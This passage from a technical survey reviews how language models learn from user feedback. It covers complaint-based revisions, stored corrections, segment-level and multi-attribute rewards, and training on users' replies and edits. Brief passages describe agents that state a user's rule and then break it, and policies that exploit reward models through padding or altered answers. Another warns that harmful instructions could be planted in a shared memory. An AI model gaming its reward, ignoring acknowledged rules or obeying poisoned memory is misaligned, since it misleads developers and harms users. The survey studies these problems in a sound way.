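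The results for planted errors are fairly reliable. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic grader about whether the error was gone in the 94 revisions they could assess (kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On 63 revisions from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. The same grader also selected the cases in which only the feedback-based answer had fixed the fault, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real conversations may be the grader's.

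The grader also gives feedback-based revisions an advantage on real conversations. It checks whether a revision did what the user's complaint asked for, and only one of the two revising models had read that complaint. The results therefore show that models can follow users' feedback, but not that the answers became more accurate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat these results as an approximation because a complaint like "that's wrong" doesn't show the grader what a correct answer would be.

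Gemini models also planted the errors, wrote the artificial complaints, produced the large model's revisions and graded everything. Early results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, suggest that the findings vary a lot between models. Feedback raised its success rate only from 48.5% to 54.7%, and the judge chose the answer that fixed the fault 95.2% of the time.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint often helps a model repair the answer it refers to. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't train a model, so their findings don't refute the poor WildBench results. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also removed feedback that reflected one person's taste. Liu and colleagues relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as a grader, and either could have favored style over a successful correction. Developers have good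 reason to use complaints for immediate repairs, but should test separately whether the repaired answers are useful for training.

### Storing corrections for later conversations

Correcting an answer helps only the user who complained, unless the system stores the feedback. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of user feedback. When a user asked "What word is similar to good?", GPT-3 answered "wood", which sounds similar. The user explained that "similar to" meant "with similar meaning". The system stored the question with the explanation, and added the explanation to the prompt whenever someone asked a similar question.

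On questions about relations between words, GPT-3 interpreted the task correctly 37% of the time without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit gave 80%. The gains were smaller on moral judgments, where accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% in one test and from 34.4% to 45.2% in another. GPT-3's output also included its interpretation of each question, so users could correct a misinterpretation without knowing the right answer.

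The main difficulty was finding the right correction, because similar situations can be described in very different words. For example, filing a false time sheet and telling your parents you're studying while you're at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but their descriptions share almost no words. In a sample of errors on the harder moral test, 18% came from retrieving an irrelevant correction. The experiments were also limited to a single, simulated user who was honest.

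A newer system, *COUNTERMEM* (2026), tests a correction and only then stores it with the conditions for reusing it. Suppose an agent must find people aged at least 18 and writes `age > 18`, which excludes people who are exactly 18. The system tries `age >= 18` on the same data. If the result improves, it can save both versions and note that the correction applies when the request includes the boundary value. If a later request is for people strictly above 18, the agent should then keep `age > 18`.

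Agents may also retrieve a correction but fail to follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built 19 coding tasks from corrections that real users gave their agents, such as a request to clean up temporary files, and tested whether six models followed 29 such preferences.

| How the agent received earlier corrections | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
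| Relevant rules in the prompt | 54.0% |
| All rules in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with automatic checks | 70.1% |

Some agents acknowledged a rule, or repeated it in their plan, and then broke it. TellOnce therefore turns each lasting correction into a rule with a stated scope and exceptions, and adds an automatic check where it can. The check may be a short program or an LLM judge, and the system tries it on examples before using it. If an agent is about to break a rule, the check can block the action or ask for a revision. The system doesn't use rules whose meaning is unclear. In further tests with simulated users, agents using TellOnce violated fewer preferences than agents using any of the other methods tested, but their violation rate still ranged from about 13% to 69%, depending on the model and the tasks.

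A lesson can be too specific to help with the next task. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) had a model turn comments on its writing into general advice and save it in text files that people can also read and edit. Over 12 mixed tasks, its scores averaged 0.78 on the last task of each type, compared with 0.52 without memory or feedback. But the evaluator used the same scoring guide to write its comments and to grade, so the saved advice partly described what the test rewarded.

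Too much summarizing causes the opposite problem. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model that rewrites its whole collection of lessons after each task eventually shrinks it to a short, uninformative summary. A developer can reduce this risk by changing one entry at a time and keeping the original correction beside it.

More elaborate memory systems aren't necessarily better. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 11 datasets with simulated user feedback, and none consistently beat an ordinary search through past conversations and feedback. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, the model did best with no memory at all. Performance also rose and fell as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks. The researchers think this is because systems such as Mem0 store feedback as a set of facts rather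 than as evidence about how to do a task. A searchable log is a sensible starting point, and developers can compare more complicated systems against it.

The system also has to decide which users' conversations a lesson should affect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the real feedback for complaints that apply to everyone, and only 47.9% passed. The system should store the rest, at most, in the memory of the user who gave it.

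Errors in a shared memory can reach other users immediately, without a training run. Madaan and colleagues warn that someone could insert harmful instructions into the memory, and that a stored correction may contain private information. Shared lessons therefore need the same filtering as training data. The researchers see such a memory as a temporary store that prevents repeated mistakes during the weeks or months between training runs, then supplies examples for the next run.

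## Training on marked passages and separate quality scores

A stored correction helps only when the system retrieves it and the model follows it, so a lasting fix usually requires training the model. But common training methods reduce the feedback on each answer to a single score or preference, which discards most of what a detailed complaint contains. Researchers have tried to keep more of that detail by training on the passages people marked, or on separate scores for qualities such as correctness and length.

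### The credit problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback, the reward model gives one score to a finished answer. The training algorithm attaches that score to the answer's last token (a small piece of text), and every earlier token gets no reward. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) calls this a sparse signal. The algorithm has to work out which part of the answer led to the score. This is known as the credit problem, and it gets harder as answers get longer.

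Suppose a user asks how to delete inactive accounts, and the model writes three sentences, one of them false. If a true sentence is worth +1, a false one is worth −1, and 80% of the model's sentences are true, then an average sentence is worth 0.6 and an average three-sentence answer 1.8. This answer is worth 1, which is 0.8 below average. With a single score for the whole answer, the simplest algorithms apply that −0.8 to every sentence. If each segment has its own score, the algorithm can instead compare each sentence with the average of 0.6.

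| Sentence | Single score | Segment scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Use DELETE with a WHERE clause that selects inactive accounts." | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| "You can undo the deletion at any time." (false) | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| "Run a SELECT with the same condition first to check the rows." | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Training on a single negative score makes the whole answer less likely, including the two good sentences as well as the false one. These misplaced penalties tend to even out over thousands of answers, because false claims appear more often in low-scoring answers, but this takes more data. Many algorithms also train a value model, which predicts the final score from a partial answer. Its prediction may drop after the false sentence, but it has to learn this from the same final scores.

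### A reward model for each type of error

Wu and colleagues made an early case for segment scores in 2023. They trained a small model to answer questions from Wikipedia passages, had workers mark the errors in more than 2,800 of its answers, and trained a separate reward model for each of three types of error.

| Type of error | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the reward model |
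|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9%, on pairs of answers |

A reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences predicted only 57.2% of their choices. The combined reward for the token at position $t$ is:

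$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

- $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$. For relevance and facts, it is +1 if the model detects no error and −1 if it does.
- $w_k$ is the weight of that type of error. Wu and colleagues used 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.
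- $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the segment's last token and 0 everywhere else, so each reward arrives as its segment ends.
- The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied to each token.

All three sentences about deleting accounts are relevant. With these weights, each true sentence gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the false one gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The model receives the completeness reward at the end of the third sentence.

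The cleanest test of segment scores covered only one type of error, toxic language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue prompts without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single score for the whole text, while the other received a reward after each sentence equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the versions differed mainly in when the rewards arrived. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. However, Wu and colleagues used the same detector for training and testing, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

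On the Wikipedia questions, workers checked 200 answers from each model. The model trained with segment scores made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. The workers preferred its answer overall 61 times and the other model's 49 times, with 90 ties. That difference could easily be chance, so it's less clear that people liked its answers more.

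### Turning marked passages into preference pairs

Marked passages can also help without a reward model. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that uses them to produce better versions of an answer, then trains a model on the differences.

1. An annotator reads a question, a source document and two answers, and highlights the passages they like or dislike.
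2. For each passage, they tick one or more reasons, such as "It's too wordy", and can add their own. The form offers 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, based on a pilot study.
3. The model that wrote the answer receives all the feedback on it and rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. A program rejects any sequence that changes too much in one step.
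4. Each version and the next one form a preference pair, with the later version as the chosen response.

If an annotator marks the second sentence about deleting accounts as false and the third as wordy, this produces three versions of the answer and two preference pairs.

When DPO compares neighbouring versions of an answer, the training signal comes only from the edit and the text after it. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Up to the first changed word, both versions have the same tokens in the same context, so those terms cancel when the loss subtracts one answer's score from the other's.

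The small dataset consists of 277 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to demanding questions about restaurant and shop reviews, news, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked, about 4.7 per answer, and only 145 they liked. CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training on this feedback with the Elo rating system, which is also used to rank chess players.

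| What the model trained on | Pairs | Rating from people | Rating from an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final versions only, by supervised fine-tuning | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two original answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
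| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary choices means people would prefer the model trained on edits about 73% of the time. But the human ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the gap's 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The advantage of neighbouring versions over a single jump to the final version isn't statistically significant, so a developer could probably rewrite all the marked passages at once and lose little.

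The experiment lacks an important comparison with a model that revises its answers without human marks. Liu and colleagues found that fresh answers often scored as well as answers based on a complaint, so some of this gain may come from rewriting alone. CH-Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested feedback written by a model, or any model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Training on the near-identical pairs with standard DPO also made the model break down completely in some cases, so the researchers used a related loss designed for such pairs. A half-edited answer may even be worse than the original, for example if its new second sentence contradicts a third sentence that the model hasn't rewritten yet.

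### Dividing a single score automatically

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human preferences about segments are hard to obtain. Some researchers therefore keep the single score and use software to divide it among the segments. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes a method based on Shapley values from game theory, which credit each part with its average contribution to the total as the parts are added in different orders. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences, then among the tokens within each sentence. These methods need no extra annotation, but they can't add information. If the reward model doesn't detect that a deletion is permanent, dividing its score won't identify the false sentence, but a user's mark can.

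Scoring smaller units of text isn't always better. In an example from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), a reward model that scored individual tokens gave high rewards to parts of a repeated sentence, while one that scored meaningful segments gave the repetitions low rewards. Token-level signals can also come from a user's follow-up message.

### Scores for separate qualities

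Feedback on a whole answer can also be detailed if annotators score several qualities separately. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-known public example. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators scored about 37,000 samples for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains the same five scores, each from 0 to 4, for two answers to each of 10,681 prompts.

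A reward model trained on this data predicts all five scores. Training the policy requires a single number, so the researchers combined three of them:

$$\text{total} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Another developer might want a different balance. In this invented example, two correct answers differ only in helpfulness and length.

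| | Brief answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 |
| Total with the weights above | 6.95 | 7.60 |
| Total if each point of verbosity also costs 0.4 | 6.55 | 6.40 |

Both totals use the same annotators' scores, but the penalty for verbosity gives the brief answer the higher score in the second. A policy trained on the second total would learn to write shorter answers.

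Wu and colleagues saw this happen in training. When they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other weights the same, answers became 46% longer. The share of sentences that the reward model classified as free of factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of segments classified as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. The longer answers contained more material from the source passages, which made them more accurate but less focused.

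Some pairs of qualities can be improved together. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured how often two qualities favor different answers. In the HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in only 2.7% of cases, and training improved both at every weight tested. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of cases, and which one improved depended on the weight. In UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, closely correlated qualities didn't reliably improve together. Developers therefore have to measure the conflicts in their own data.

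A weighted sum also lets one quality compensate for another, so fluency can make up for a factual error. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training on a combined score favors whatever is easiest to improve. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies still combine the rewards into one number, but some adjust the weights during training. Lagrangian relaxation, for instance, can raise the weight on correctness whenever correctness falls below a set minimum. Another method puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, so that one with a wide range doesn't dominate.

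### When separate scores help a reward model

Training on more quality scores doesn't always produce a better reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five HelpSteer2 scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better on RewardBench, scoring 93.0 compared with 92.4. Training on written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the choice scored 90.0.

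The five scores may have contained little extra information. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, and coherence averaged 3.6 out of 4, so almost every answer was coherent.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later extracted more information from written comments. It used a language model to turn the comments in HelpSteer3 into yes-or-no judgments, such as "code readability: no", and required the model to quote the part of the comment that supported each judgment. The resulting dataset contains 1,414 principles, chosen to fit each answer rather than fixed in advance. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and compared it with a reward model trained on overall preferences about the same prompts and answers.

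| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on overall preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on principles, tested only on accuracy of information | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on principles, tested on one suited to each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Most of the gain on JudgeBench came from giving the reward model a suitable principle for each kind of question, so a developer has to know what matters in each domain.

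The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with this kind of feedback. Its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training on overall preferences. But the principle-based reward model in this test reasoned step by step before judging. That reasoning may account for part of the improvement, and it made the reward model about a hundred times slower.

### The cost of marking and the problem of disagreement

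Detailed annotation takes little extra time when people are already reading carefully. In a study by Wu and colleagues, workers took about as long to mark errors as to compare answers. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for comparing them alone. These figures don't apply to a user who would otherwise press thumbs-down in a second.

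Such a user might mark just one passage. CH-Wang and colleagues think that could be enough, because training on a sample of 277 pairs worked about as well as training on all 1,303. But that sample included later edits, made after the model had fixed other passages. One mark per answer is closer to their first-edit condition, which scored about 95 points lower with human judges.

Annotators also disagree about what to mark. Exact agreement in the CH-Wang study was negligible, though annotators weren't asked to find every fault and might have accepted each other's marks. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), three people marked the words "multilingual BERT" as part of an unsupported claim and a fourth marked nothing. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that the overlap between people's marks had an F1 of only 0.51 out of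 1 even for the types of error they agreed on most, and that agreement on rare errors was very low.

Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting a whole sentence as false if any part of it was marked. Agreement on these larger units was high, at 85%, though some of it was chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues let the model edit beyond the marked words, so the exact boundaries of the marks mattered less.

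Annotators find it no easier to agree on scores for separate qualities. Early in the HelpSteer2 project, agreement was 0.47 for correctness, 0.34 for verbosity and 0.17 for coherence, where 1 is perfect. After clearer instructions and filtering, it reached 0.79, 0.55 and 0.43. The filtering removed about half of all annotations and kept the three most similar ones for each answer, which in itself raises agreement.

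### More reward models to exploit

Each additional reward model is another approximation that a policy can learn to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs containing a good answer and an answer altered to get an undeserved high score. Every model had at least one serious weakness. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

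Segment scores can also reward padding. In the formula above, every relevant, true sentence adds 0.8 to the total, so a policy can raise its score by adding true sentences that nobody needs. A developer can reduce this incentive by averaging over segments or penalizing length.

Using several reward models can also keep a language model from improving one quality at the expense of another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward model, answers grew 76% longer and copied large parts of the source passages. Without the reward model for facts, the language model answered directly but invented more. The remaining reward models scored some of these answers very highly. Developers should therefore track each score separately during training, because the combined score can rise while one quality gets much worse.

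### From trained annotators to ordinary users

All these results depend on carefully selected people. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, checked their work throughout, and warned that users of a released model don't always give clean feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators, and required degrees for science questions and professional experience for code. It asked them for one overall preference with a short reason instead of five separate scores.

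The filtering is even harder to reproduce than the expertise. The RLBFF researchers kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a private chat, usually only one person judges each answer, so the developer has no other judgments to compare with theirs. The developer could instead pool similar complaints about similar answers, but this would lose the rare faults that only one user noticed.

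Users may not need to mark the passage themselves. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that language models can agree with human annotators about as well as screened crowdworkers agree with each other. If a user comments "you can't undo this", a model could highlight the sentence about undoing the deletion, and the user could confirm the highlight with one click. The developer would then get a marked passage, a reason and the user's agreement, with little more effort from the user than an ordinary comment takes.

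## Training on what users write next

A follow-up message can contain as much detail as a marked passage, and users write it without being asked. But training requires a target text, a preference or a score, and a message such as "this deletes everyone" is none of these. Researchers have used such messages to produce a better answer to train on and to score each word of the original answer.

### Preference pairs from dissatisfied users

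*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. GPT-4 checked each user message for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, adapted from the SPUR method, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human experts about dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50), but the experts agreed with each other about as much.

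GPT-4 then summarized what each dissatisfied user wanted, such as "concise and direct answers". The faulty answer became the rejected response. GPT-4 wrote the chosen response using instructions that included the summary and, because some users wanted harmful content, a reminder to be safe. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both responses and had the summary only when writing the chosen one.

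Training on the GPT-4 version raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval and from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard. But most of this gain didn't depend on user feedback. When Shi and colleagues instead trained Phi 3 on GPT-4's answers to 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which involved no user feedback, it reached 32.5% and 30.5%. The difference was clearer on new prompts from dissatisfied users, where Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%.

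### Rewrites guided by the user's reply

Jin and colleagues trained a model on its own rewrites instead of a stronger model's. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions.

In guided rewrites, the model reads its old answer and the user's reply, then revises the answer. The revision becomes the chosen response, and the old answer becomes the rejected one.

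User-based rewards cover requests that received no feedback. The model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics. It then writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model is given the list and scores each answer, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

Both versions train with DPO, but every probability also depends on $p_u$, the summary of user $u$'s preferences:

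$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x, p_u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x, p_u)}\right)\right]$$

In ordinary DPO, a preference pair from a user who likes statistics trains the model to add statistics for everyone. If the prompt includes the user's summary, the model can instead learn to add statistics for users whose summaries mention them.

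The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, used a summary of each user's preferences to compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table also gives AlpacaEval scores, corrected for LLM judges' tendency to favor long answers.

| Training | Overall win rate | Overall, with the user's summary in the prompt | AlpacaEval |
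|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the reply or the old answer | 46.3% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Guided rewrites | 52.0% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's preferences | 47.9% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 52.5% | 77.9% |

Guided rewrites raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 for rewrites from scratch. The 5.7-point difference may come from the users' replies, or partly from the old answer, since rewrites from scratch used neither. On AlpacaEval, which involves no particular user, the two methods almost tied after correcting for length. Without that correction, guided rewrites led by 38.5% to 31.0%, which suggests that they trained the model to write longer answers.

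Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the starting model 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so this result doesn't show how much the replies contributed.

The training data also had an unusual flaw, because a user's complaint may refer to a mistake that isn't in the answer before it. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. If Llama's version of the database command already had a `WHERE` clause, "this deletes everyone" would prompt the model to repair a correct answer.

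### How much of the gain is due to users?

Jin and colleagues filtered the guided rewrites with an existing reward model, discarding any that scored lower than the original answer, along with pairs that seemed to come from unclear prompts. Without filtering, guided rewrites improved results by only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With filtering, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points, though their main tables imply about 22 points for each.

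So the raw replies were nearly useless for training on their own, while rewriting without replies achieved most of the improvement. The replies added something once a reward model had selected among rewrites based on them. This selection protects the model from users' bad suggestions, but it also means the model can't learn much from users where the reward model is wrong.

Reward models might also learn from users. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on real conversations, without annotated preference pairs. These models had 4 or 8 billion parameters but did better than some conventional reward models with 70 billion. They were especially good at recognizing correct answers, perhaps because users often complain about long answers that are wrong.

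Jin and colleagues also tested guided rewrites on reasoning, but had to simulate the users because no public dataset contained suitable conversations. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked each step for correctness. The simulated user pointed to the first bad step ("Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error") without correcting it. After training on the rewrites, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. It improved on science questions as well as mathematics.

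This shows that a model can benefit from learning where it went wrong, even if nobody gives it the answer. But these users were never wrong about where the error was, and most real users couldn't find the first faulty step in a hard proof. The researchers report no from-scratch comparison for reasoning, so it's unclear how much pointing out the error helped.

### Scoring the old answer in hindsight

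A rewrite changes many words that the user never complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by not writing a new answer at all. Their method is called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model rereads its old answer with the user's reply added to the original prompt, and calculates how probable each token would have been if it had known the reply in advance. If token $i$ has probability $q_i$ without the reply and $q_i^{+}$ with it, its score is:

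$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i^{+}}{q_i}$$

A token gets a positive score if it becomes more probable and a negative score if it becomes less probable. Training then raises or lowers the token's probability given the prompt without the reply, according to that score. On average, this is equivalent to using the model with hindsight as a teacher for the model without it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented.

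| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

SDPO attributes most of the error to the comma because the model should have stopped there. Once the model has written "YES, water", the rest of the sentence is predictable with or without the complaint. SDPO can therefore locate a fault much as a marked passage does, without an annotator or a reward model.

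SDPO also handles changes of subject well. In one example, a user asks for an email and then writes, "What is 27*4?" The scores for the email's tokens stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing. SDPO has more trouble when the user adds a requirement to the same task. If a user receives the command they asked for and replies, "Only the ones older than a year", SDPO would probably penalize parts of a correct answer.

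### Does SDPO maximize what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a mathematical argument that SDPO increases the user's hidden reward $r(x,y)$, meaning how much the user really values an answer. The argument makes three idealized assumptions:

- Users are more likely to send replies that bring them more reward. The probability of reply $o$ is proportional to $p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, where $p(o \mid x)$ is how likely the reply is before considering the answer.
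- The model updates on the reply exactly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would require.
- The value of an answer equals the average reward of the replies that follow it.

Adding up the token scores gives a score for the whole answer. Under these assumptions, its average over possible replies is:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_i A_i\Big] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

The researchers acknowledge that real users and models don't behave this way. The extra term is also a problem because $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer as well as the prompt. In DPO, the similar factor $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels out. If one answer makes every possible reply worth one point more to the user, $r$ and $\log Z$ both rise by one, so the score doesn't change. The argument is useful for intuition, but it doesn't guarantee that SDPO gives users what they want.

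### What SDPO achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies. They used the conversations but not the preference pairs. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval (exact instructions) | Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
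|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B got worse at mathematics and coding, which was the only clear loss, but it also had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Many of the other changes are under one point, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The researchers think SDPO works best when a model is good enough to understand what a user's reply implies about its earlier answer.

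The gains didn't come from imitating ChatGPT's answers in these conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because many came from older, weaker models.

Selecting conversations with feedback also helped. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its mathematics and coding score fell by 0.6. That loss is small for unselected data, but a developer would still do better to select conversations with feedback.

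### Learning from users' edits

An edit is easier to interpret than a reply because it shows the text the user wanted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways a developer can use a single edit. The developer can fine-tune the model on the edited text, treat the original and edited versions as a preference pair, or use reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing users need to do.

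To compare the first two uses, they simulated users who edited summaries and emails. Some users made every change they wanted, and others fixed only some of the faults each time. The table shows how much editing the trained model's answers still needed, measured as word changes divided by answer length.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
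|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as the target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edited text preferred to the original (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to reproduce a partly corrected text also teaches it the remaining faults. DPO only requires the edited version to be better than the original, so partial edits harmed it less. But with full edits to summaries, DPO left users with more work than no training did. Combining the two methods worked very well for summaries and less reliably for emails. Misra and colleagues therefore suggest keeping several trained models and learning from new edits which one to use.

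How much a user edits an answer is a crude measure of how bad it was. Adding `WHERE status = 'inactive'` to a SQL command changes only a few words but can prevent serious data loss, while a user may rewrite half of an accurate email to suit their style.

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the preference behind each edit, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". For a new document, their system, CIPHER, found the most similar earlier documents, combined the preferences inferred from them, and added the result to the prompt. This reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

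These users were also simulated. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) criticizes the test, having found only a weak correlation between how accurately a system inferred the preferences and how well it wrote.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), two simple methods of learning from edits gave much less encouraging results with real people than with simulated users. Simulated users and 30 people edited summaries to suit a particular audience. Both methods improved the summaries after a single example from simulated users. When people did the editing, showing the model their earlier edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences seemed to help, but everyone in that group had mostly just deleted sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method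 was worth the extra computation.

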